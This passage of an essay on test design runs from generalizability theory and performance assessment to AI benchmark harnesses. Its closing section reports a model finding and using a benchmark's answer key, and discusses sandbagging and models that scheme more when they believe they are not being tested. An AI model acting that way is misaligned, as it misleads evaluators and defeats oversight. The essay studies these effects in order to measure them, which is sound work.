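With California's five tasks and three raters, the coefficient is 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.099 + 0 + 0.010), or 0.73. With a single rater it would fall only to 0.70. With ten tasks and one rater it would rise to 0.82, even though each student would receive ten marks instead of 15. A tester should therefore spend money on more tasks here rather than more raters.

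Comparing students with a fixed standard is harder than ranking them, because the difficulty of the tasks no longer cancels out. Brennan's coefficient for such comparisons adds the task and rater components to the error, and California would need ten tasks to reach 0.80 on it, compared with nine for ranking. He also shows how the error affects pass decisions. If the pass mark is 2 on the scale from 0 to 4 and each student does eight tasks with one rater, an examiner who wants 95% confidence in a decision can pass only students who score at least 2.6 and fail only those who score 1.4 or less.

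### How many realistic tasks a score needs

In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) analysed the California data along with two other school studies and two military ones. The science study, which Crooks and colleagues cite, used students' notebooks recording their work on the paper towels and sow bugs. In the mathematics study, students wrote answers to practical problems, such as describing a green rectangle over the telephone so that a friend could draw it, or choosing the best fence for a dog run of 24 square yards.

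The military tests were about as authentic as tests can be. Retired non-commissioned officers watched Marine Corps riflemen do 35 tasks from their job, such as preparing a helicopter landing zone and giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation. In the Navy study, machinist's mates read gauges, operated equipment and dealt with emergencies in a ship's engine room. Two examiners marked each step right or wrong, and a task's score was the proportion of steps done correctly.

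| Study | People tested | Person-by-task share of variance | Coefficient for one task and one rater | Reported number of tasks for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

In all five studies, the person-by-task interaction was the largest source of error, while variation due to raters was zero or negligible. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough.

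The numbers in the last column follow from the coefficients for a single task. Call that coefficient r. Since r is the person variance divided by the person variance plus error, the ratio of error to person variance is (1 − r)/r. Averaging over n tasks divides the error by n, so

G = 1 / [1 + (1 − r)/(rn)]

For G to equal 0.80, the term (1 − r)/(rn) must equal one quarter, which gives

n = 4(1 − r)/r

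The formula gives 22.7 tasks for r = 0.15, 15.0 for 0.21, 8.5 for 0.32 and 17.1 for 0.19. These match the reported figures of 23, 15, 8 and 17, except that California needs a ninth task to pass 0.80, as Brennan's calculation confirms. For the Marine Corps, the formula gives 29 tasks rather than the reported 35, and rounding in the coefficient does not explain the difference.

Standardized conditions could not have removed this error, because within each study everyone already did the same tasks and the scoring was consistent. People had different strengths, so an examiner who saw a rifleman do one job well learned little about how he would do on the next.

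Some reformers suggested that the result arose because the researchers had defined science too broadly or used tasks that were too different from one another. Shavelson and colleagues answered that California's tasks fitted the state's own science curriculum, and that making tasks more alike might make them less representative of the subject. Students' results varied considerably even across the six nearly identical boxes of hidden electrical components.

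They also thought the result was unsurprising, because a multiple-choice science test typically has about 40 questions. At 30 seconds each, those questions take 20 minutes, whereas Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a dependable score from the California tasks would take two and a half hours.

Realistic tasks are more affordable when the conclusion is about a group. Shavelson and colleagues calculated that ranking schools with a coefficient of 0.80 would take 25 students per school doing ten tasks each, or 100 students doing five. Judging each school against a fixed standard would take about 100 students and 12 tasks. Crooks and colleagues favour testing only a sample of students in national monitoring because the same money then pays for a much richer set of tasks.

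The finding about raters depends on how the raters work. Brennan recalls studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers gave widely different grades to the same essays and the same geometry answers. Those results did much to encourage objective tests. He attributes the disagreement partly to untrained raters and the lack of agreed scoring rules, both of which later testers could correct. Scoring is therefore where control has most clearly improved performance tests. Crooks and colleagues caution that stricter rules can also make raters ignore important qualities that only professional judgement can detect.

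### Tasks and days

Most studies test each student on a single day. If a student does unusually well on one task, researchers cannot tell whether the task suits her or whether it just went well that day. For this reason, Cronbach, Brennan and two colleagues argued in 1997 that what researchers had called a person-by-task interaction might partly be an interaction between person, task and occasion.

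Shavelson and colleagues already had a small data set that could separate the effects of task and occasion, from 26 students who did the paper-towel and sow-bug tasks in May and again in October. The person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance, and the interaction of person, task and occasion accounted for 59%. The students' overall standing relative to one another was stable from May to October, but the task a given student did better on often changed. The coefficient for one task, one rater and one occasion was only 0.04, partly because nearly all the students scored high and so differed little.

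*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later reanalysis, supported the criticism and attributed the large variation to both interactions. A tester could address differences between tasks by sorting them into similar groups and taking a few from each, but can reduce variation between days only by using more occasions or more tasks.

Shavelson and colleagues had compared direct observation of students in realistic tests with three cheaper substitutes: notebooks, computer simulations and short-answer questions. They found that only notebooks could reasonably replace observation. The reanalysis also found computer simulations just as exchangeable with observation as notebooks were, though the instability of students' performance limited how well any of the methods agreed.

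Just as a person's performance can vary from day to day, a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that an evaluation with one run cannot separate this random variation from real interactions. He audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

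### How a fixed condition can raise reliability and lower validity

When scores depend heavily on the task or setting, a tester may be tempted to use only one. Brennan describes an investigator who makes every task a slight modification of the others. This shrinks the person-by-task interaction and raises reliability, but it may lower validity. Kane set out this trade-off in 1982, and Brennan calls it the reliability–validity paradox.

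An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a tester wants to know people's average performance over many conditions, such as different workplaces. These averages have a variance of 1. Different people do better in different workplaces, and this person-by-condition variance is 0.5. The remaining error in a test of a given length has a variance of 0.25, however the tester divides the questions among conditions.

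First, the tester uses one fixed condition for everyone. Any advantage or handicap a person has under that condition would recur if the test were repeated. The repeatable part of the score therefore has variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the whole score has variance 1.75, so reliability is 1.5/1.75 = 0.86. But the score and the target have only the person's general level in common, so their squared correlation is 1/1.75 = 0.57.

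Suppose the tester gives everyone the same five conditions, sampled from the target domain, and would sample five new ones for a repeat test. Averaging cuts the person-by-condition variance to 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the score's total variance is 1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.35. Only the general level carries over to the repeat test, so reliability is 1/1.35 = 0.74, and the squared correlation with the target is the same.

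| Design (illustrative) | Reliability | Squared correlation with the target score |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed condition | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| One fixed condition, unlimited questions | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Five sampled conditions | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Five sampled conditions, unlimited questions | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A tester who looked only at reliability would choose the single fixed condition and get the less accurate test. A longer test would make the mistake harder to notice. With unlimited questions, the fixed condition would appear perfectly reliable, but the score would still miss a third of the variation in the target.

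Brennan finds ordinary reports of agreement between raters similarly misleading. When two raters mark the same single task, the task is a fixed condition that few readers notice. On the California figures, their scores would have a high correlation of about (0.298 + 0.493)/0.939 = 0.84, even though a single mark accounts for only 32% of the variance in students' general level of science.

None of this justifies letting conditions vary freely from person to person. Suppose that the conditions in the worked example also differ in difficulty, with a variance of 0.3, and that each person is tested under a different one. The squared correlation with the target falls to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.49. Testing everyone under the same condition raises it to 0.57, and testing everyone under the same five raises it to 0.74. Standardization means treating people alike, and a tester can do that by giving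 everyone the same varied set of conditions. The two sides of the dispute are therefore much less opposed than they seem, though a test with five conditions usually costs more to build.

Crooks and colleagues list other ways of increasing reliability that carry the same risk, including narrowing the content, using fewer formats and making the scoring criteria more uniform. They nevertheless reject education researcher Pamela Moss's suggestion that an assessment can sometimes be valid without being reliable. The example supports them, since the squared correlation is not higher than the reliability in any row of the table.

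### The same limits in AI evaluations

Researchers have begun to apply generalizability theory to AI systems, with the model in place of the student. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks for AI agents to find out how dependably such benchmarks rank the underlying models. Adding similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few other conditions, notably harnesses.

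Variety among the tasks helped much more than their number. Hardy and colleagues projected that a ranking meant to hold across different kinds of agent work would have a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks were spread over nine. The nine benchmarks ranged from web browsing and customer service to scientific programming. They note that this result supports conclusions about new tasks of the kind found in benchmarks, but does not establish that the benchmarks represent real use.

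The judge can also be a fixed condition. Many developers have an AI model score the answers of other models. Anand collected 350,000 such judgements, with nine judges scoring each answer from 0 to 5. If V(s) is the variance between the systems under test and V(sj) is the interaction between systems and judges, then the coefficient for a test with one judge can never exceed

V(s) / [V(s) + V(sj)]

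This formula does not include the number of questions. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine of Anand's judges and 0.80 with only the six current models among them. On the three other sets of questions, the ceiling with those six was between 0.83 and 0.93.

This differs from the results of Shavelson and colleagues, whose trained human raters put people in nearly the same order. The AI judges had the same scoring instructions, yet on MT-Bench they differed enough in which systems they favoured to limit what one judge's scores could establish. Better instructions reduced the number of judges needed. Anand found that, on matched questions, reaching 0.80 took three judges with MT-Bench's own scoring method, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers, and 18 with a general-purpose scoring guide.

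Asking judges to choose the better of two answers removed almost all disagreement among the judges, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A developer who always put the new model first would get consistent results biased in that model's favor. Anand presented each pair in both orders, which let him measure the effect of position.

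### One realistic setting is still one condition

People who argue for authentic assessment often recommend a single real setting, such as a hospital ward or one company's software. In the worked example's terms, that setting is a fixed condition, just as a laboratory would be. A nurse may do well on the ward because its routines suit her, and she will keep that advantage each time she is tested there.

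How much this matters depends on what the test is used to conclude. Suppose a company tests a coding agent on the company's own software to predict how the agent will do there. Any advantage or handicap particular to that software is then part of what the company wants to measure. With the variances used above, the squared correlation between the test and the target is 0.86, the same as the reliability. For a test spread over five other companies' software, it would be only 1/(1.35 × 1.5) = 0.49, so the company should test on its own software.

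The figure depends on what the company's result is used to predict, even though the realism of the single setting stays the same. It falls to 1/(1.75 × 1.5) = 0.38 for performance at one different company. For performance across companies in general it is 0.57, compared with 0.74 for the test that samples five companies.

The calculation treats every condition as equally typical of the target domain, which makes artificial conditions seem more representative than they are. A closed driving course has no traffic, so skill on it may have less in common with ordinary driving than skill on one public road has with skill on another. Realism can therefore improve a test by keeping it inside the target domain, but one realistic setting still does not represent all the others. A tester who can use only one setting should choose the one that the decision concerns, and name it when reporting the score.

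## Tools and help during the test

Once testers have chosen a setting, they have to decide what help to allow. Accountants use spreadsheets and doctors use reference works, so a test that takes these away differs from the job. But if the test allows them, a good result may be partly due to the tools.

Human tests mostly allow a tool if the skill it replaces is not part of the construct. This rule fits Messick's account of irrelevant difficulty. In a physics examination without calculators, some students lose marks for slips in long division that have little to do with their knowledge of physics. But in a test of long division, a calculator would replace the skill being tested. GCSE mathematics, which most pupils in England take at about 16, has one paper without a calculator and two with one. This suits a course that teaches both arithmetic and problems in which arithmetic is only a means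 to the answer.

The rule applies to what a tool does, and one device can do several things. All calculators do arithmetic for the student, but some also solve equations, so an algebra examiner may have to ban those and allow the rest. Using a tool also takes skill, and a student who has never used a graphing calculator will lose time looking for keys. Where professionals rely on a tool, skill with it may be part of the construct. In that case, a bookkeeping test without a spreadsheet would fail to measure some of the skills bookkeepers need.

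All this assumes that people agree on the construct. If the mathematics teacher who argued with Wiggins is right about multiplication tables, students who pass a problem-solving test with calculators may still have a weakness that holds them back a year later.

### Open books

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in internal medicine and re-examines them in a programme called Maintenance of Certification. According to ABIM (2017), physicians asked for an open-book version of the exam because they look things up every day when treating patients, and the board ran a trial.

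In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 physicians to one of four conditions. Two were closed-book, and two gave access to UpToDate, an online medical reference. In each pair, one group had the usual time and the other had 15 extra minutes. Everyone answered the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60 (I.M. Matters, *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance*, 2017).

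Physicians with the reference consulted it on 45% of the questions and averaged 110.3 seconds per question, compared with 79.2 seconds for the closed-book groups. The main result was that questions separated more able physicians from less able ones better when the reference was available. Discrimination, the measure of this separation, averaged 0.39 with the reference and 0.34 without, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The questions also appeared to measure the same single factor in both formats. Stronger physicians seemed to gain more from the reference than weaker ones, according to *MOC* (2017), a news report on the trial. A plausible reason is that physicians need to know a good deal of medicine to know what to look up.

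The random assignment makes this good evidence that the reference did not spoil the examination. But the physicians were volunteers whose results did not count towards their certification, so they may have tried less hard than usual. They also had only one reference to consult. Three of the four authors worked for ABIM, which was considering UpToDate as a supplier.

The trial is much weaker evidence for the physicians' complaint that a closed-book examination is unlike practice. That complaint is about extrapolation from the examination to practice, while discrimination and the number of factors are properties of the examination itself. In a survey afterwards, 87% of respondents felt that using the reference reflected how they practise, but the trial did not compare anyone's score with how their patients fared. Steven Weinberger of the American College of Physicians made a similar point in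 an editorial published with the trial, when he called for reform to put relevance to patients and physicians ahead of how well a question discriminates.

The result also depends on the time limit. Only 54% of respondents said they had enough time to look things up. If physicians had a whole day, they could check almost every answer, and the examination might measure patience more than medical knowledge.

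Older research is less favourable to open books. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, searched the literature up to June 2013 and found 4,192 studies, of which 37 met their criteria. Thirty of these examined test performance, but only five covered psychometrics and logistics. Students generally took longer over open-book examinations and did better on closed-book ones, particularly when they had prepared more for the closed-book examination.

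Preparation may explain why students do better without their books. A student who expects to have the book can put off learning what is in it. In the ABIM trial, 43% of the physicians surveyed said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book examination. Allowing a tool can therefore change what people know when they arrive, as well as what they can do during the test. The trial provided little evidence about this effect, because participants had little reason to prepare for an examination that did not count.

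Durning and colleagues found too little evidence to justify using only open-book or only closed-book exams, and suggested combining them. A later review, *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)* (2023), looked at long-term learning. Its results were mixed overall, but students forgot less after closed-book assessments. A licensing body that cares about what doctors remember in an emergency therefore has a reason to keep some questions closed-book, even if doctors often consult references in the clinic.

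### Extra time and other accommodations

An accommodation changes the test conditions for people whom the usual conditions would hold back. Common examples are large print, extra time and a person who reads the questions aloud. As with tools, an accommodation should not replace a skill that the test is meant to measure. Having the questions read aloud replaces reading, so it is acceptable in a mathematics test but defeats the purpose of a reading test. Extra time reduces the need for speed, which is clearly part of what the test measures when a motorcyclist makes an emergency stop, but usually not when a student writes a proof.

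Testers can also check an accommodation against data. It should help the people who need it and do little or nothing for everyone else. Researchers call this the interaction hypothesis because the accommodation's effect depends on the group. For example, a poor reader taking a mathematics test has a negative I (the term used earlier for irrelevant influences), and having the questions read aloud moves it towards zero. A good reader's I is already near zero, so having the questions read aloud changes it little.

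The table gives invented average scores out of 100 for two accommodations.

| Accommodation (illustrative) | Students who need it: without → with | Other students: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Questions read aloud | 52 → 64 | 70 → 71 |
| Extra time on a rushed test | 52 → 64 | 70 → 79 |

Reading aloud passes the check, so the school can offer it to the first group alone and compare their 64 with the others' 70. Giving it to everyone would barely change the gap, from 6 points to 7.

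Extra time fails the check, even though it helps the first group just as much. The gap again looks like 6 points if only that group receives it, but would be 15 if everyone did. The school then has to decide whether it meant to measure speed. If it did, extra time changes what the test measures. If not, the time limit was hurting everybody, and the school should relax it for all.

Some researchers accept a weaker standard, called differential boost, under which an accommodation may help everyone as long as it helps the intended group more. Extra time would meet that standard here, because it raises the intended group's scores by 12 points and the other group's by 9. But comparing the groups would still be misleading if only one of them received extra time.

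The check can also give a false pass when the other students already score close to full marks. They have little room to improve, so any accommodation will seem to help only those who need it. Some AI scores are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### What a harness supplies

A language model on its own only turns an input into an output. Unlike a person, it can't carry out actions itself, and it retains nothing from one request to the next. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends it the task, carries out the actions it outputs, returns the results and repeats the cycle. The harness also determines how much of the earlier work the model receives and which tools it can use. In a test of long tasks, an evaluator can't remove the whole harness the way an examiner can take away a student's calculator, because the model couldn't do the tasks without it.

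ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how much a harness can matter. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, and 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

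In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the tasks that ARC Prize keeps for official testing. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

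OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and instead of dropping old material, it used compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. With these changes, the same model's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The model tested did badly when that reasoning was missing, like a student who prepared for an open-book exam and had to take it without the book.

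### Three policies for choosing a harness

One policy is to give every model the same harness, which supports a claim about how models compare under one set of conditions. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test that supports this concern. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

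Testing every model the same way doesn't guarantee that the conditions suit them equally well. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the common harness put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage, much as small print makes a mathematics test harder for people with poor eyesight.

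A second policy is to find the best harness for each model. This supports a claim about what a model can do when skilled people work hard to get results from it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. One such result is enough to refute the claim that the model cannot do these tasks.

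Scores obtained with different harnesses are a poor basis for ranking models, because they depend on how much effort and skill went into each harness. They also depend on how results are selected. Zeng and colleagues got their 99% by running Claude Opus 4.8 first, rerunning every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and keeping the higher score, so the figure reflects two models and some second attempts. Safety rules raise the separate question of how hard a developer should try to elicit a capability before declaring that a model lacks it.

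The third policy is to test a model in the harness of the product that people will have, which helps predict what they will get from it. OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound if the question is what users will get. The policy also closes one of the gaps that Reynolds described, where a developer tests a model but the customer buys a product built around it. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the score whether the model or the software around it is responsible for the result, and the score may go out of date when the company updates either one.

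After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. An examiner who allows calculators but bans crib sheets makes much the same distinction. Chollet admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

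### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features each company designed for its own models, including retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for keeping both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions, and it values consistent comparison between companies. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. ARC Prize labels each result with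 the harness that produced it.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for the strongest models at the end of the year. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra are included for comparison.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
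| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | none reported | – |

Whether 70.3% or 100% is the right score for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on the construct, as with a calculator. The adapter replaces the skill of choosing what to write down. The standard score is the relevant one if that skill is part of the intelligence ARC Prize wants to measure, but the adapter score is better if the construct is the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. Comparison with people gives some reason to prefer the adapter score, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down.

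The table shows how two current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, score on both harnesses. The same model leads on both, but the gap shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5. Changing the harness moved Argon's score by more than 31.4 points, which is the gap between the best and worst of the three current models on the standard harness. These results fit Hardy and colleagues' finding that agent benchmarks cover too few harnesses to rank models reliably.

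Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness. Ranking each model by its highest published score would put it last, but those scores come from different test conditions. OpenAI's July comparison had a similar flaw. In official testing, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI compared Opus 5's 30.2% with its own result of 38.3%, but that result came from a different harness and from the public games, and Opus 5 had the benefit of neither.

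The check for accommodations could show whether the standard harness is unfair to some companies. If retained reasoning helped only some models, the standard harness would be putting an irrelevant obstacle in their way. If retained reasoning helped all models about equally, it would only make the test easier. The published scores don't show which is true, because GPT-6.2 Astra reached the maximum score with a gain of 29.7 points, and Fable 5.2 could gain at most 18.8. Finding out which models benefit most would take a harder set of games.

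The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for relying on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. The criticism of the comparison is fair, but the headline gives the model too little credit. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, and most of that rise must be due to the model. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, the older model had reached only 38.3% on the public games. The 99.9% score depended on both GPT-6 Astra's ability and the adapter.

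Even the adapter reproduces only part of a product. ARC Prize's testing policy excludes tools such as code execution unless the test configuration declares them. It also bans web search because a search could leak the private tasks, a reason unrelated to what the test measures. In a separate trial with the PRO-LONG harness, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

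### Time, money and moves

A tester also has to decide how long the test-taker may work. A student's limit is set in minutes, but a model's can be set in time, money, the amount of text it produces or the number of actions it takes. Limiting one of these may have surprising effects on another. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

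| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

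On the standard harness, turning reasoning off to save money would have nearly doubled the cost and produced a much lower score. The cost probably rises because a model that plans badly takes more actions, and each action costs money.

Effort matters a great deal on the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, so an evaluator who tested it in only one harness would get the wrong idea about the other. Maximum effort scores highest on the standard harness, and high effort scores highest with the adapter. But the adapter scores all lie within 3.2 points of one another and ARC Prize uses a single run for each, so their order may be due to chance.

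Giving every system the same budget makes scores easier to compare, but capable systems may exceed it. ARC Prize's policy caps each official run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than that. Every run in the table cost more. ARC Prize published the scores with their costs anyway, which was more informative than leaving them out but makes them harder to compare with the score of any model that had to stop at the cap. Its competitions have a far stricter limit. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, entries had $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Such a limit rewards cheap methods, and the results show little about what an expensive system could do.

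Money is an even worse common measure for people and machines. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses. At electricity prices, the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less. Counting actions avoids this problem, since a person and a model can make the same moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The count excludes thinking time between moves, so it measures how much experience of the game a player needs, not how much computing.

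A company choosing an agent should test agents with the budget it would allow in practice, including how long its staff would wait. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should keep raising the budget until the score levels off. ARC Prize reports that scores typically do level off as thinking time increases. Publishing scores at several budgets serves both purposes, because each reader can find the budget nearest to their own.

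## Knowing that one is being tested

A test can allow every tool people use at work and still differ from work, because the people taking it know it is a test. The physicians in the ABIM trial could look things up as they do in the clinic, but they knew that someone would mark their answers.

In 1988, the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied to jobs the distinction between maximum performance (people's best) and typical performance (their ordinary work). They argued that a test measures maximum performance when people know someone is evaluating them, accept that they should do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort.

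Researchers measured the speed and accuracy of supermarket cashiers both in their ordinary work, which electronic checkouts recorded, and in a test where they rang up standard trolleys of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two measures were only weakly related, so a supermarket that promoted the fastest cashiers in the test would often have passed over people who were faster at work.

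A later meta-analysis of such studies estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at .42, which means that each accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance, perhaps because people differ less in effort when everyone is trying hard. An announced test may therefore predict ordinary work poorly even if it measures skill well.

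### The same patients, announced and unannounced

Medical licensing depends on the assumption that doctors who do well in an examination will do well in practice. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) checked this in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* by testing the same Dutch doctors both when they knew they were being tested and when they did not.

The researchers trained six women and six men as standardized patients, who present a case in the same way each time and then report what the doctor did. The cases were tension headache, acute diarrhoea, shoulder pain and a check-up for diabetes. Of 442 general practitioners invited, 137 agreed to receive such patients without knowing when they would come. The researchers chose 36, mainly because their practices were within 30 km of the university, and sent the patients at least a year after the doctors had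 agreed. The doctors had promised to report any patient they suspected. In 156 visits, including those to three pilot practices, no doctor detected a standardized patient.

Five months later, 34 of the 36 came to the medical school for an announced test. They saw the same four cases, played by different people, in rooms fitted out like their own. The researchers filmed them, told them to do their best and put them under no time pressure.

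The scoring followed national standards that sort a doctor's actions into obligatory, intermediate (not essential but harmless) and superfluous. For a headache, asking about the location of the pain is obligatory and measuring blood pressure is intermediate. The total score is the number of actions of all three types.

| Average for four consultations together | In the surgery | In the test |
|---|---|---|
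| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Intermediate actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| Total score | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

Doctors took about 50% more actions in the test. Of the 27 additional actions, 12 were obligatory and 11 were superfluous, so the obligatory share of all actions fell from 68% to 60%.

The test did not rank the doctors correctly, as it would have if every doctor had done half as much again. The correlation between the two total scores was −0.04, and for obligatory actions alone it was 0.00. Rethans and colleagues then calculated an efficiency-time score, the obligatory share of a doctor's actions divided by the length of the consultation. On this score the correlation was 0.45, and they concluded that a test can predict practice only if it takes efficiency and time into account.

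Their figures suggest the narrower conclusion that the test mainly identified doctors who were quick or slow in both settings. Efficiency on its own hardly correlated between the two, whereas consultation time on its own had a correlation of 0.49. Leaving out the diabetes case raised the efficiency-time correlation to 0.77. The doctors explained that they would normally spread a diabetic check-up over several visits, which is a good reason to think the case suited the test badly. But the researchers left it out after seeing the results, so the higher figure deserves less weight.

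With 34 doctors, a 95% confidence interval around −0.04 runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.30, so a weak positive relation remains possible. Both parts used the same cases, so the low correlation cannot be due to some doctors drawing cases that suited them. It may be partly due to doctors having good and bad days, as the students in the science studies did. The test also differed from practice in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of doctors knowing they are being tested, someone would have to announce the visits but hold them in the surgery, with other patients waiting.

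The unannounced visits were both standardized and authentic. Every doctor saw the same complaints, presented in the same way, and was scored by the same rules, but worked in their usual surgery, with their usual time pressure and habits. The patients had to enrol with each practice four months before their visits, and the researchers could use only complaints that a healthy person can act out.

### What recognition can do to a model's score

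A doctor who knows about a test usually tries harder. How an AI model will act if it recognizes one is less obvious. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists possibilities that would bias results in opposite directions. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. On a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to score higher than it should.

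Claude Opus 4.6 used the answer key while being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model noticed its question was oddly specific, guessed which benchmark it came from and then found the key.

Vishwarupe and colleagues are concerned that signs of a test have become inputs that affect what models do. They do not claim that models are aware in any philosophical sense. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25% and the claim is false.

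Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over mixed conditions cannot determine the differential between a model's behavior in tests and in real use, so more testing of the usual sort will not reveal it. For example, if half the conditions are test-like, a model that always does something in tests and never in real use will average 50%, the same as a model that does it half the time everywhere.

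It helps to split the differential into two parts. Let q₁ be the share of tests in which a model takes itself to be in a test, and q₂ the share of real cases in which it wrongly does so. Let d be the change in the rate of the behaviour when it believes this. If nothing else differs between the two settings,

differential = (q₁ − q₂) × d

The numbers in the example would arise if the model recognized 80% of tests, never mistook real use for a test, and schemed in 25% of the cases it thought were real but never when it thought it was being tested. If the tests were more realistic and the model recognized only 40% of them, the measured scheming rate would be 15%, enough to refute the safety claim.

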